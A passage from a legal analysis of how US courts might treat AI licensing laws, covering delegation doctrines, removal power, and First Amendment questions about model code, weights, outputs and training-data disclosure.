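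Under Gorsuch's test, Congress could ban the release of any model that officials find would enable a novice to make a biological weapon, because Congress would have chosen the policy and left officials to establish a fact, but it could not ban "unsafe" models and let an official decide what "unsafe" meant.

### How rarely challengers have won

The Supreme Court has struck down a delegation to public officials only twice, both times in 1935. In 2000 the law professor Cass Sunstein joked that the nondelegation doctrine had had one good year and 211 bad ones. FDLI, an organisation for food and drug lawyers, notes that commentators have at times called it "dead".

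*The Myth of the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2017), by Keith Whittington and Jason Iuliano, examined federal and state challenges from before 1940 and found that courts had upheld delegations almost as a matter of course. It rejected the claim, made by some advocates of a stricter test, that courts enforced one until the New Deal. A companion study of more than a thousand challenges found that the doctrine had all but vanished from federal courts but was thriving in state courts. A state AI licence may therefore be more exposed to a nondelegation challenge, under the state's own constitution, than a federal one.

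These counts show that a challenger starts with very poor odds, but they understate the doctrine's influence. Congress may draft more carefully because of it. Judges also sometimes narrow a statute to avoid the constitutional question, which the counts record as a failed challenge. In 1980, for example, four justices read a requirement of "significant risk" into a workplace safety law, partly because the law might otherwise have delegated too much. The chemical industry escaped a strict limit on benzene without winning a nondelegation ruling. Cases from before 1940 also cannot predict how today's justices will vote, and a decision from 2025 is better evidence.

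### The telephone fund

American telecom carriers pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. The FCC sets the rate every quarter, using forecasts from a private non-profit company. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had handed over its taxing power without capping the amount.

The Fifth Circuit struck down the arrangement. According to The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change*, it held that the combination of the broad statute and the private company's role was unlawful, but not that either was unlawful alone. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

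Kagan wrote for the majority that the statute limited the FCC. It required the agency to raise an amount "sufficient" to support the service, which set a ceiling as well as a floor, and it specified whom the money should help and which services could qualify. She refused to require a numerical cap, because a cap of several trillion dollars would meet that requirement without restraining anyone. The Court also rejected the private-delegation claim because, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, the FCC had kept all the decision-making authority and used the company only for non-binding advice.

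Gorsuch, dissenting with Thomas and Alito, regarded the payments as a tax, for which Congress had to set a rate or a limit. Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett joined Kagan's opinion in full, although Roberts and Kavanaugh had both shown sympathy for a stricter test in 2019. A challenger to a federal AI licence would need two more votes than the dissenters had.

The majority's version of the test still requires some care in drafting. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, points out that all three main opinions stress proportionality and context, and suggests that lower courts may develop both. Proportionality means that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. A sentence or two of guidance could support a registration form, but Congress would have to give much more to an official who can keep a company's main product off the market.

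The challengers lost, but they also gained a narrow reading of the FCC's powers. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research*, an advocacy group's commentary that favours a stricter doctrine, notes that Kagan cited *Loper Bright* in that reading. An AI agency could likewise save its statute by accepting narrower powers than it wanted.

### Clear authority for major decisions

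The major questions doctrine has limited the government far more than the nondelegation doctrine. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used its authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants to shift electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar. Coal plants would have had to cut their output or subsidise cleaner generation. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), Roberts wrote for six justices that an agency claiming such an extraordinary power must point to clear authorisation from Congress. His reasons were that the EPA had found a transformative power in a little-used provision and that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme. Kagan dissented, arguing that Congress had deliberately used broad words so that the agency could respond to new problems.

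The Court used similar reasoning to stop a national pause on evictions, a vaccine rule covering 84 million workers and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. It upheld one large measure, a vaccine requirement for staff at health facilities that take federal money. That requirement resembled conditions the health department already imposed on hospitals.

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) applies to agency decisions of any size. Herring fishermen objected to paying for government-required observers on their boats, under a statute that did not mention such payments for their fishery. Since 1984, under *Chevron* deference, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court ended that practice and told judges to find the best reading themselves. Judges may still treat the agency's view as evidence, and give it more weight if it is well reasoned and consistent.

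But the Court also said that the best reading of a statute is sometimes that Congress gave the agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term or by using words such as "reasonable". Judges then check only that the agency has stayed within its limits and explained its decision. If an AI bill leaves "frontier model" undefined, a judge may end up defining it. Congress could leave most of that choice to the Secretary of Commerce by authorizing the Secretary to define the term by rule, within stated limits.

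### The tariff case

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the President respond to foreign threats after declaring an emergency. President Trump used it in 2025 to impose tariffs on nearly every trading partner, which at one point brought the total rate on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. He relied on two words in a long sentence of the Act, "regulate" and "importation". Small businesses and 12 states sued.

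The Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on 20 February 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. The six justices in the majority agreed that Congress treats taxing and regulating as separate powers, but they split three to three over the major questions doctrine.

Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied the major questions doctrine. Roberts noted that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in nearly half a century, and that the government claimed trillions of dollars were at stake. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Kagan counted 99 combinations of verbs and objects in the key provision and found that, apart from regulating imports, none of them raised revenue. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented. They thought Congress had clearly authorised tariffs,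 and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

Even the three justices who applied the major questions doctrine disagree about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's lawmaking power, so Congress must clearly state that it is delegating a major power. Barrett treats it as a way of reading words in context, and would accept less explicit evidence that Congress meant to delegate the power. A statute that let an agency "set conditions for the safe development" of AI, and elsewhere funded staff to examine licence applications, might satisfy Barrett but not Gorsuch.

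According to Lawfare, the major questions doctrine may prove more fragile than the result suggests, but the Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) counts four separate opinions that embraced it in different ways. That count matters more for a domestic AI licence, because the dissenters objected to using the doctrine against tariffs but accept it in domestic cases. Six justices would therefore probably apply it to an agency that claimed licensing power under an old statute.

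Roberts also rejected an exception for emergency statutes, though only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part. He quoted a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". An official could not expect these three justices to read a vague emergency clause broadly just because a model posed a serious danger.

### A looser rule for foreign affairs

The dissenters relied heavily on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936). In 1934 Congress had let President Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. The Curtiss-Wright company sold machine guns to Bolivia and challenged the indictment that followed. The Court upheld the delegation, reasoning that the President needs more discretion in foreign affairs than would be acceptable "were domestic affairs alone involved".

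In his *Learning Resources* dissent, Justice Thomas argued that the nondelegation doctrine covers only rules that set the conditions for taking away life, liberty or property. He regards importing as a privilege, so he thinks Congress may let the President control it. But he would not let Congress delegate its core power over domestic conduct, even in unambiguous words. He might therefore uphold very broad export controls on model weights but reject a licensing requirement for releasing the same weights at home.

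Roberts did not settle how far the looser rule extends. The government had conceded that presidents have no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, a concession Lawfare calls the case's structural foundation. But the President does have some constitutional power of his own over national security and foreign relations, so a restriction on foreign access to a model would be easier to defend than the tariffs were. A restriction on American users would be harder to present as foreign policy, even if the government feared that foreign spies were among them.

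### Stretching an old statute

Supporters of AI regulation have sometimes looked for a licensing power in existing laws. The main candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President collect information about industry and direct companies to put defence orders first. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Act to make developers report large training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had challenged it in court.

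Mark and Scher argue that the Act could not support a licence, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to keep products off the market. An official might treat advanced chips as scarce materials, but model weights are harder to call scarce because they are easy to copy. They have no doubt that a court would treat the matter as a major question, given that private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024. Their argument is strong against an approval licence but weaker against a reporting duty, because the Act expressly allows the government to demand information.

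IEEPA's wording is more useful because it lets the President act through "licenses" and "prevent or prohibit" transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A ban on selling a foreign military contractor access to a model would fit that language far better than a tariff did. But the Act does not cover purely domestic transactions, and it bars the President from regulating trade in informational materials. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because of the limit on informational materials, and a developer could argue that published model weights are also informational materials.

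The National Institute of Standards and Technology already tests models, but it cannot license them either. Mark and Scher point out that its statute lets it write standards but not enforce them. An agency that regulates a particular use, such as medical devices or aircraft, can set rules for AI in that use without claiming authority over general-purpose models.

A new licensing statute would remove most of these difficulties. Congress does not have to list every future rule, but it should state that officials may stop a model's release and specify separately whether they may stop training. Officials could still exceed their authority. For example, if Congress allowed short emergency orders against individual models and the Secretary renewed them indefinitely against every model above a certain size, the affected companies could argue that the Secretary had used a power to deal with incidents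 to impose an industry-wide moratorium.

### Fines without a jury

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. It tried the case before its own judge and fined him and his firm $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that he was entitled to a jury in federal court, because the fine was meant to punish and the charge closely resembled an ordinary fraud claim. The majority distinguished a 1977 decision that allowed in-house fines for breaking workplace safety rules, because those rules had no equivalent in the common law.

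An AI agency would have a reasonable argument for itself fining a developer that released a model without a licence, because the common law has no such offence. Its argument for fining a developer that lied in a licence application would be weaker, because that resembles common-law fraud. Congress can avoid the dispute by requiring the agency to sue for penalties in federal court. This would be slower, but an agency that could suspend a model immediately would not depend on a quick fine.

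*Jarkesy* is less useful to a developer whose licence is refused or revoked, because the decision depended on the use of a money penalty as punishment, and neither action imposes one. Such a developer would do better to argue that the procedure was unfair, although that argument failed for the Chinese carriers.

### Private verifiers

Congress has less freedom to delegate power to private companies than to federal agencies. A 1935 law let the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal and representatives of more than half the miners jointly set maximum hours for the whole industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because it gave some companies power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. Four years later, the Court upheld a revised scheme in which local coal boards proposed prices and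 a federal commission approved or changed them.

Lower courts have applied the distinction to modern bodies, with mixed results. In 2008 Congress had Amtrak, the passenger railway, help write punctuality standards that affected the freight railways whose tracks it used. The D.C. Circuit found an unlawful private delegation in 2013. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose, and the D.C. Circuit then ruled that Congress could not let a self-interested company regulate its competitors. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit repaired the law by removing an arbitration clause that had let Amtrak refuse the government regulator's terms.

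In 2020 Congress let a private authority write rules on doping and track safety in horse racing and gave the FTC only a limited power to reject them. The Fifth Circuit struck down the law in 2022. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change the rules itself. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits then upheld the law, but the Fifth ruled against it again, this time because the private authority could investigate and punish people. On 30 June 2025 the Supreme Court vacated all three decisions and told the lower courts to reconsider them after *Consumers' Research*.

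FINRA, a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision, tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ordered FINRA not to expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that expulsion would put Alpine out of business before any government official reviewed the case, and that a later reversal might come too late. The ruling was preliminary, but this reasoning applies well to AI licensing.

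A verifier that inspects a developer and reports to the Commerce Department resembles the company that advised the FCC, because the department can disagree with the report and do nothing. The legal position would change if a statute barred the release of any model without a verifier's approval. Without further review, a refusal would then bind the developer at once, so Congress would have to let an official review it before it took effect, or at least very soon afterward. The official would also have to exercise real judgment. The Fifth Circuit doubted that the FCC was really making the decisions on the telephone fund, and a department with few AI specialists would face similar suspicion if it endorsed every report.

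A verifier paid by the developer has a conflict of interest, but a milder one than the coal producers had in *Carter Coal*, because it does not compete with the firms it judges. An industry body run by leading labs, already at risk under *Schechter*, would be much more like those producers.

### An independent AI commission

Some AI licensing proposals assume an expert commission that presidents cannot easily control. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the FTC, without alleging the inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance that the statute required for removal. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld that protection.

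On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the President and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies, so the President must be able to dismiss its leaders at will. Sotomayor, dissenting with Kagan and Jackson, argued that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* to shield some decisions from politics, including those about managing nuclear energy.

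A commission that granted and revoked AI licences would exercise executive power in the same way. Congress could still give it several members with fixed terms, but the President could replace them after a decision he disliked. If Congress protected the members from dismissal anyway, a court would probably strike down that protection and keep the commission, as the Supreme Court did with earlier agencies. Congress would then have given powers to a body the President controls, though it might have granted them only to an independent one.

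Gorsuch raised that problem in a concurrence. The FTC and similar agencies still hold broad power to make rules and judge disputes, but now they all answer to the President. A company out of favour might survive one agency's investigation only to face a second agency's rule and a third's prosecution. Gorsuch would therefore enforce the limits on delegation more strictly. Kavanaugh, by contrast, had written in *Consumers' Research* that broad delegations to independent agencies were especially troubling because the President could not control them. *Slaughter* largely removes that objection. Presidential control of a future AI commission might lead Gorsuch to support a challenge to it and Kavanaugh to reject it.

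The Court left some room for independence. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court did not decide the status of the Federal Reserve, and that it held in a separate ruling that day that the administration had failed to let a Fed governor argue her case before dismissing her. An AI agency has no history comparable to the Fed's to rely on. Roberts also distinguished executive power from work "of an investigative and informative nature" that assists Congress. Congress could try giving protected status to a testing institute that published its findings but decided nothing, while a Secretary granted or refused the licences. That design is untested in court, but a president who overrode the institute's experts would at least have to do so in public, with their report available to a reviewing judge.

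### From "public interest" to a number

The wording of the licensing standard affects nearly all these claims. The table compares five sample rules for refusing permission to release a model.

| An official may refuse a licence if... | Nondelegation claim | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|
| release is not "in the public interest" | Would probably fail if the rest of the statute explains the aim | Almost unlimited discretion |
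| the model poses an "unreasonable risk to public safety" | Would probably fail | No stated level of risk |
| the model poses a material risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident | Would very probably fail | "Material" leaves the probability open |
| the yearly chance of such an incident exceeds 1 in 10,000 | Would almost certainly fail | No reliable way to measure it |
| tests show that the model gives a novice usable help with a biological weapon beyond what is already public | Would fail even under Gorsuch's test | Covers only the listed danger and concerns what the model tells users |

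The radio cases support the first wording, though they depended heavily on the context of radio. "Unreasonable risk" has closer support in *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), in which the Court upheld an instruction to set air quality limits at the level "requisite to protect the public health". The Court added that Congress must give substantial guidance when a rule affects the whole economy. A bill that said only "unreasonable risk" would be at risk of being struck down, especially if more justices adopt Gorsuch's view.

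The casualty figures in the third wording resemble those in California's SB 53. A judge would understand from them that Congress was concerned about disasters, not biased or offensive answers. An official who refused a licence because a model criticised the government would be acting outside the statute, and the developer could win without a constitutional argument.

A numerical probability standard would probably restrain officials less than it seems to. Nobody has a validated method for estimating a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe, and experts' estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand. As Kagan observed about revenue caps, a number does not guarantee a real limit. Courts require agencies to connect their conclusions to evidence, so a developer could challenge the estimate as arbitrary and might well succeed. The plurality in the 1980 benzene case treated a one-in-a-billion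 cancer risk as plainly insignificant and a one-in-a-thousand risk as plausibly significant, but those figures could draw on records of exposed workers.

The test based on a specific ability leaves an official the least discretion and gives a judge the most to check. It is also the most likely to bring strict scrutiny if the model's output counts as speech.

Congress could list several such abilities and let the Secretary add comparable ones by rule, after public comment. That clause would keep the law current for longer, and a challenger would also target it under the major questions doctrine. The Secretary could safely add help with chemical weapons to a list that already covered biological weapons, but adding the ability to replace office workers would need a new vote in Congress.

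## Are weights and outputs protected expression? The dispute of 2023 to 2026

If a licence depends on whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer can argue that the government is licensing speech. The strength of that argument depends on what the licence controls. Engineers write training code and use it to train a model's weights, the weights produce outputs, and people read the outputs. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects any of these stages, and scholars disagree about which has the strongest claim to protection.

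### Training code

The claim that training code is protected expression has the most support in precedent. As Mark and Scher point out, people write, analyse and refine the algorithms that train and run a model, usually in Python, and graduate courses teach the same techniques. Researchers use this code to explain ideas to one another, as Bernstein used his encryption program.

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, would give algorithms less protection. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), he treats them as instructions. Courts have let governments punish people for distributing instructions on tax evasion, drug manufacture and contract killing, and he would apply intermediate scrutiny to algorithms. The D.C. Circuit took a similar approach in a 2022 copyright case described in *Intentionally Unintentional*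 (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025). The government conceded that code written for people to read is expressive, but won because the law targeted what the code did.

Most licensing proposals do not restrict training code. Whether that code is protected expression would matter if the government classified AI research, as it does nuclear weapons design. Mark and Scher think classification is sound policy, but they expect a court to treat it as a classic prior restraint, subject to the Pentagon Papers test. They also suggest that a company's code may receive less protection than a professor's. That is doubtful as a general rule, since newspapers are also businesses and their speech is protected.

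### Weights

In early 2024, after reports that the Commerce Department might restrict exports of some AI systems, a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla cited the encryption cases to warn that courts might strike down controls on publishing weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replied that those cases protected source code because people use it to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly tell a machine what to do. He compared a short Python program, which anyone with basic Python can follow, with a list of a model's weights, which even an expert cannot understand without running the model or analysing it with other software.

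Publishing weights does teach people something about the model. Rozenshtein responds with an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing somebody a padlock to take apart may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make padlocks speech. Judge Krause made the same point with the example of bank robbery in the 2026 printed-gun case.

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, add that conduct usually counts as expression only if the actor intends a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. People don't write a model's weights and can't simply read them. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise treat releasing weights as conduct and would instead protect people's right to receive the outputs.

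Paradis argues that weights have the strongest claim to protection and algorithms a weaker one, the reverse of Mark and Scher's order. He describes weights as data representing a huge body of human speech. In his view, it doesn't matter that weights are unreadable in raw form, because the pits on a compact disc are unreadable too. He also argues that speech doesn't need a clear message, since the Constitution protects music. He adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts, so the weights carry a point of view that somebody chose.

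The compact disc is a weak comparison because a player reproduces the song that the musicians recorded, while a model produces sentences that nobody recorded. Paradis accepts that difference but thinks it is irrelevant under existing doctrine. It is relevant under Krause's test, which depends on how people use a particular piece of code and what it conveys. Paradis also moves too quickly from "pure speech" to strict scrutiny. Under *Turner*, a rule that burdens speech without regard to its content receives intermediate scrutiny, and a computing threshold applies regardless of whether a model learned from Fox or MSNBC.

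Some developers could still win. Suppose a university team alters a model to demonstrate a hidden bias and publishes the weights so other researchers can examine it. The team is using the weights much as Bernstein used Snuffle, which would support an as-applied challenge by the team but would do little for a company that publishes weights for customers to run.

Rozenshtein concedes that a ban on distributing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models at all, just as the government could not ban a video game by outlawing its object code. He thinks this problem is small because most people use models through the cloud. He also concedes that somebody might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation. In that case he would apply intermediate scrutiny and expect the government to win.

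### The act of training

The government cannot evade the First Amendment by restricting the steps that come before speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, partly because exemptions left a handful of large papers paying most of it. A developer could compare a licence requirement for large training runs to that tax, since the requirement also falls on a few firms and on what they need to produce language.

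The comparison works only if training is part of a developer's own expression. Paradis thinks it is, because developers select and weight their data with care. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the majority wrote that compiling and curating other people's speech is expressive, even when a social media company does it with algorithms. But the platforms in *Moody* showed their selections to users, who don't see the data a developer selects for training. Many training runs also contain no language.

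An argument based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude identifies a clearer message. The document is about 30,000 words long, sets out the values the company wants its models to have, and is used directly to train them. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, which Özden wrote in March 2026 while a law student at Cornell, discusses Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. It argues that forcing Anthropic to rewrite the constitution and train a new model on it would compel expression. It relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because the sites would express a message she rejected. Özden treats training as expressive because researchers make judgments throughout, such as when a model refuses too often or has become preachy.

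The argument does not depend on whether Claude's answers are Anthropic's speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and others had argued that they are, citing a 1943 decision that schoolchildren need not salute the flag. Özden points out that this approach leaves a gap, because if the government ordered a company to train a propaganda model and then ran the model itself, the answers would no longer be the company's.

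*303 Creative* is a better precedent against an order to change a model's values than against a licence. A licensing test of whether a model can hack into a power station does not require the developer to endorse anything. The parties in *303 Creative* had also agreed that the websites were expressive, whereas an AI company would have to prove that its weights are.

Özden recognises that the argument could protect dangerous products, and imagines a company whose robot bodyguards sometimes kill innocent people. A statute that forbids training an AI to kill would face strict scrutiny because it restricts the values taught, but one that forbids robots to kill would not, because the company could comply with a mechanical safeguard or a software filter. This suggests that drafters should regulate what a model does and let the developer choose how to comply.

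### Outputs

Chatbot answers look like speech, and scholars have proposed different speakers for them. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo suggested the programmers, and Cass Sunstein suggested the users. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that the speaker is often the company that created the model.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, rejects all of these in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He argues that developers build general models to produce almost any text, including claims that nobody at the company knows or believes. Developers cannot predict a model's answer, because its rules come from training and no one can read them. Users do not know the answer either, which is why they ask. A model's outputs are no more its maker's speech than a child's remarks are the parents' speech. The model has no constitutional rights of its own. A corporation's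 speech rights come from the people in it, so if no human is speaking, owning the model does not give the company speech rights in its outputs.

Salib expects this classification to matter a great deal because he thinks effective safety laws must restrict what models say. If outputs are fully protected, the government would have to satisfy strict scrutiny or prove that the model was inciting imminent crime.

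Mark and Scher argue that the user is the speaker. Someone who writes a leaflet with a model's help intends to say something, even if the model is unpredictable. This argument is persuasive for the leaflet but less so for a user who asks how to stabilise a nerve agent, because that user is trying to learn something and is not yet expressing anything.

Salib's account is weakest where the developer has tried to control the answer. He compares the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's responses, to teaching good values to an unruly child, and says it shapes answers only in a general way. Companies have since become more deliberate about shaping answers, as Claude's constitution shows. A state order that chatbots praise the governor, or stop criticising vaccines, would concern a subject on which the developer may have a settled policy. Salib and colleagues agree that a court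 should strike down a ban on AI criticism of the government. A developer's claim to be the speaker is therefore more plausible for a policy on political answers than for a paragraph about corn beetles.

Justice Barrett raised a related doubt in her concurrence in *Moody*. She was unsure whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove hateful posts and the tool decides what is hateful. The majority left a similar question open by declining to discuss feeds that respond only to how users behave. Trial judges have begun to answer it. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose refused to block California's limits on personalised feeds, in Davila (2026), *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. According to Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*, he found that the platforms had not shown that the limits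 violated their First Amendment rights.

The best-known ruling on chatbot outputs is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued the company in Florida for negligence and for selling a defective product, and it asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage, because the company had compared its product to books, films and video games without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expressive.

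The case never reached an appeals court. In January 2026 the parties told the judge that they had agreed to settle. Her reasoning does not bind other trial judges, and she had left the company free to try again with better evidence.

### The right to receive answers

Conway did accept that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech. That right does not require a speaker with constitutional rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The law violated the First Amendment rights of the American addressees, even though the foreign publishers had none.

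Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom argues in *AI + 1A* that AI outputs are information that people have a right to encounter and judge. He thinks most of the current bills would fail strict scrutiny because they single out content, as a ban on AI companions for minors does. He would leave the states only narrow room to act.

Atkinson and colleagues answer that a model has no intention to communicate, so its text is not speech even when people read it, and nobody can have a right to receive speech that does not exist. Mark and Scher, who are more sympathetic to listeners, also warn that hearing a tree fall does not make the tree a speaker. *Lamont* does not settle the point, because people wrote the propaganda in that case. But under Atkinson and colleagues' theory, officials could, for example, forbid chatbots to mention a rival candidate, and readers would have no First Amendment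 claim.

Salib takes a middle position that avoids this result. He treats outputs either as speech by a speaker without rights, which people still have an interest in hearing, or as a tool that people use for their own speech. He would apply intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on the tool, but where only listeners' interests are at stake, he thinks a "legitimate" and "bona fide" government reason is enough. That wording comes from a 1972 case in which the Supreme Court let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. The Court relied on Congress's unusually broad power over immigration, so a judge might well refuse to apply such a lenient test to information that Americans request at home, which makes intermediate scrutiny the safer prediction.

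### Licensed professionals and AI advice

The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) weakened one argument for licensing AI models. A government might argue that because states license doctors, lawyers and counsellors, who work largely by talking, it can also license a model that gives the same kind of advice. Colorado forbids licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, sued. The lower courts treated her sessions as professional conduct, which a state may regulate for any rational reason. The justices reversed, eight to one, holding that the law, as applied to talk therapy, restricted speech based on viewpoint. They sent the case back for much stricter review.

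After *Chiles*, Congress could not lower the level of review by calling a chatbot's answers a "service" or its developer a licensed professional. But the ruling left intact the state's power to require qualifications, and it depended on Colorado having taken a side. A rule against explaining how to culture a pathogen takes no side in any debate. The ruling also protected a human speaker, so a developer would first have to answer Salib's objection. *Chiles* strengthens Barthold's prediction that broad bans on AI expert advice will fail, particularly for a ban that allows a model to give one opinion and not the other.

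### xAI's lawsuits and compelled disclosure

xAI has done more than any other developer to bring these questions to court. When it challenged Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination on 9 April 2026, it argued that an AI model is itself a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis (2026). The law would have made developers of systems used in hiring, lending, housing and similar decisions disclose and reduce the risk of discrimination. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists further claims about interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the suit two weeks later.

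No judge ruled on xAI's theory. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that the parties jointly asked for a pause because the legislature might change the law. The court agreed. According to HR Dive, xAI was to seek an injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days of any new law or implementing rule. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that Colorado had repealed the statute by July.

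The Minnesota "nudification" case has not tested it either. xAI says the ban restricts free speech, and the state says it is narrowly tailored to stop non-consensual sexual images, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). The judge refused the injunction without discussing which side was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch.

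xAI's California suit has gone furthest. A state law known as AB 2013 makes developers publish a summary of their training data. Lawfare lists some of the contents, including the approximate size of the data and whether it contains copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. xAI says the state is compelling it to speak. The First Amendment limits forced speech as well as bans, but courts are more tolerant when a business must disclose facts about what it sells.

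Courts use two tests for mandatory commercial disclosures. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a rule that makes a company disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its own product or service need only be reasonably related to the state's aim and not unduly burdensome. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), which applies a form of intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, the rule must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

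On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's training data disclosure law. Even xAI had proposed *Zauderer* as the standard, but he thought *Central Hudson* fitted better and found the law likely to meet it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). He saw no sign that the state planned to censor models because of their data. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, which is less than an injunction requires.

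xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had not ruled by 28 November, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. Groups supporting the state include the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, or S.T.O.P., whose brief compares the summary to an ingredient label. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its own brief, which argues that developers hold a monopoly on information about their systems. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad ruling for xAI could undo other transparency laws too.

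A ruling by the same court on 9 November gives a good idea of what to expect. California had ordered large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions and climate-related financial risks, and business groups sued. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes how the judges divided the requirements:

- Companies must still report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted the state's interest in informing investors.
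- The duty to report emissions by suppliers and customers probably fails strict scrutiny. The data belong to others, estimates are unreliable, and the state could publish estimates itself.
- The duty to report climate-related financial risks probably fails too, because it makes companies predict an uncertain future and give opinions on a politically disputed subject.

A summary of training data concerns what the developer has already done, like the emissions reports that survived, so xAI's prospects look poor. Rules written for frontier models are more open to challenge. A developer can state how much computing power it used, which tests it ran and what security breaches it suffered, but a duty to publish an estimate of the chance that its model will cause a catastrophe resembles the climate-risk report. A duty to describe how customers use the model resembles the reporting on suppliers.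 The state could answer that a model's dangerous abilities are a property of the product, closer to a drug's side effects than to climate politics. It could also collect predictions confidentially, which would not force the company to address the public. Both answers are untested, and the ruling is preliminary.

### When the rule concerns release, capability or content

A rule about releasing weights needs only a rational basis if weights are not speech, unless it also burdens somebody's protected speech. If weights are speech, a rule that applies above a computing threshold would probably face intermediate scrutiny. Özden thinks content-neutral rules would face only rational basis review, except where a developer could comply only by retraining the model's values, which would trigger intermediate scrutiny. That standard is too lenient for a release rule, because in *Turner* the Supreme Court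 applied intermediate scrutiny to rules that took away cable operators' control over some of their channels.

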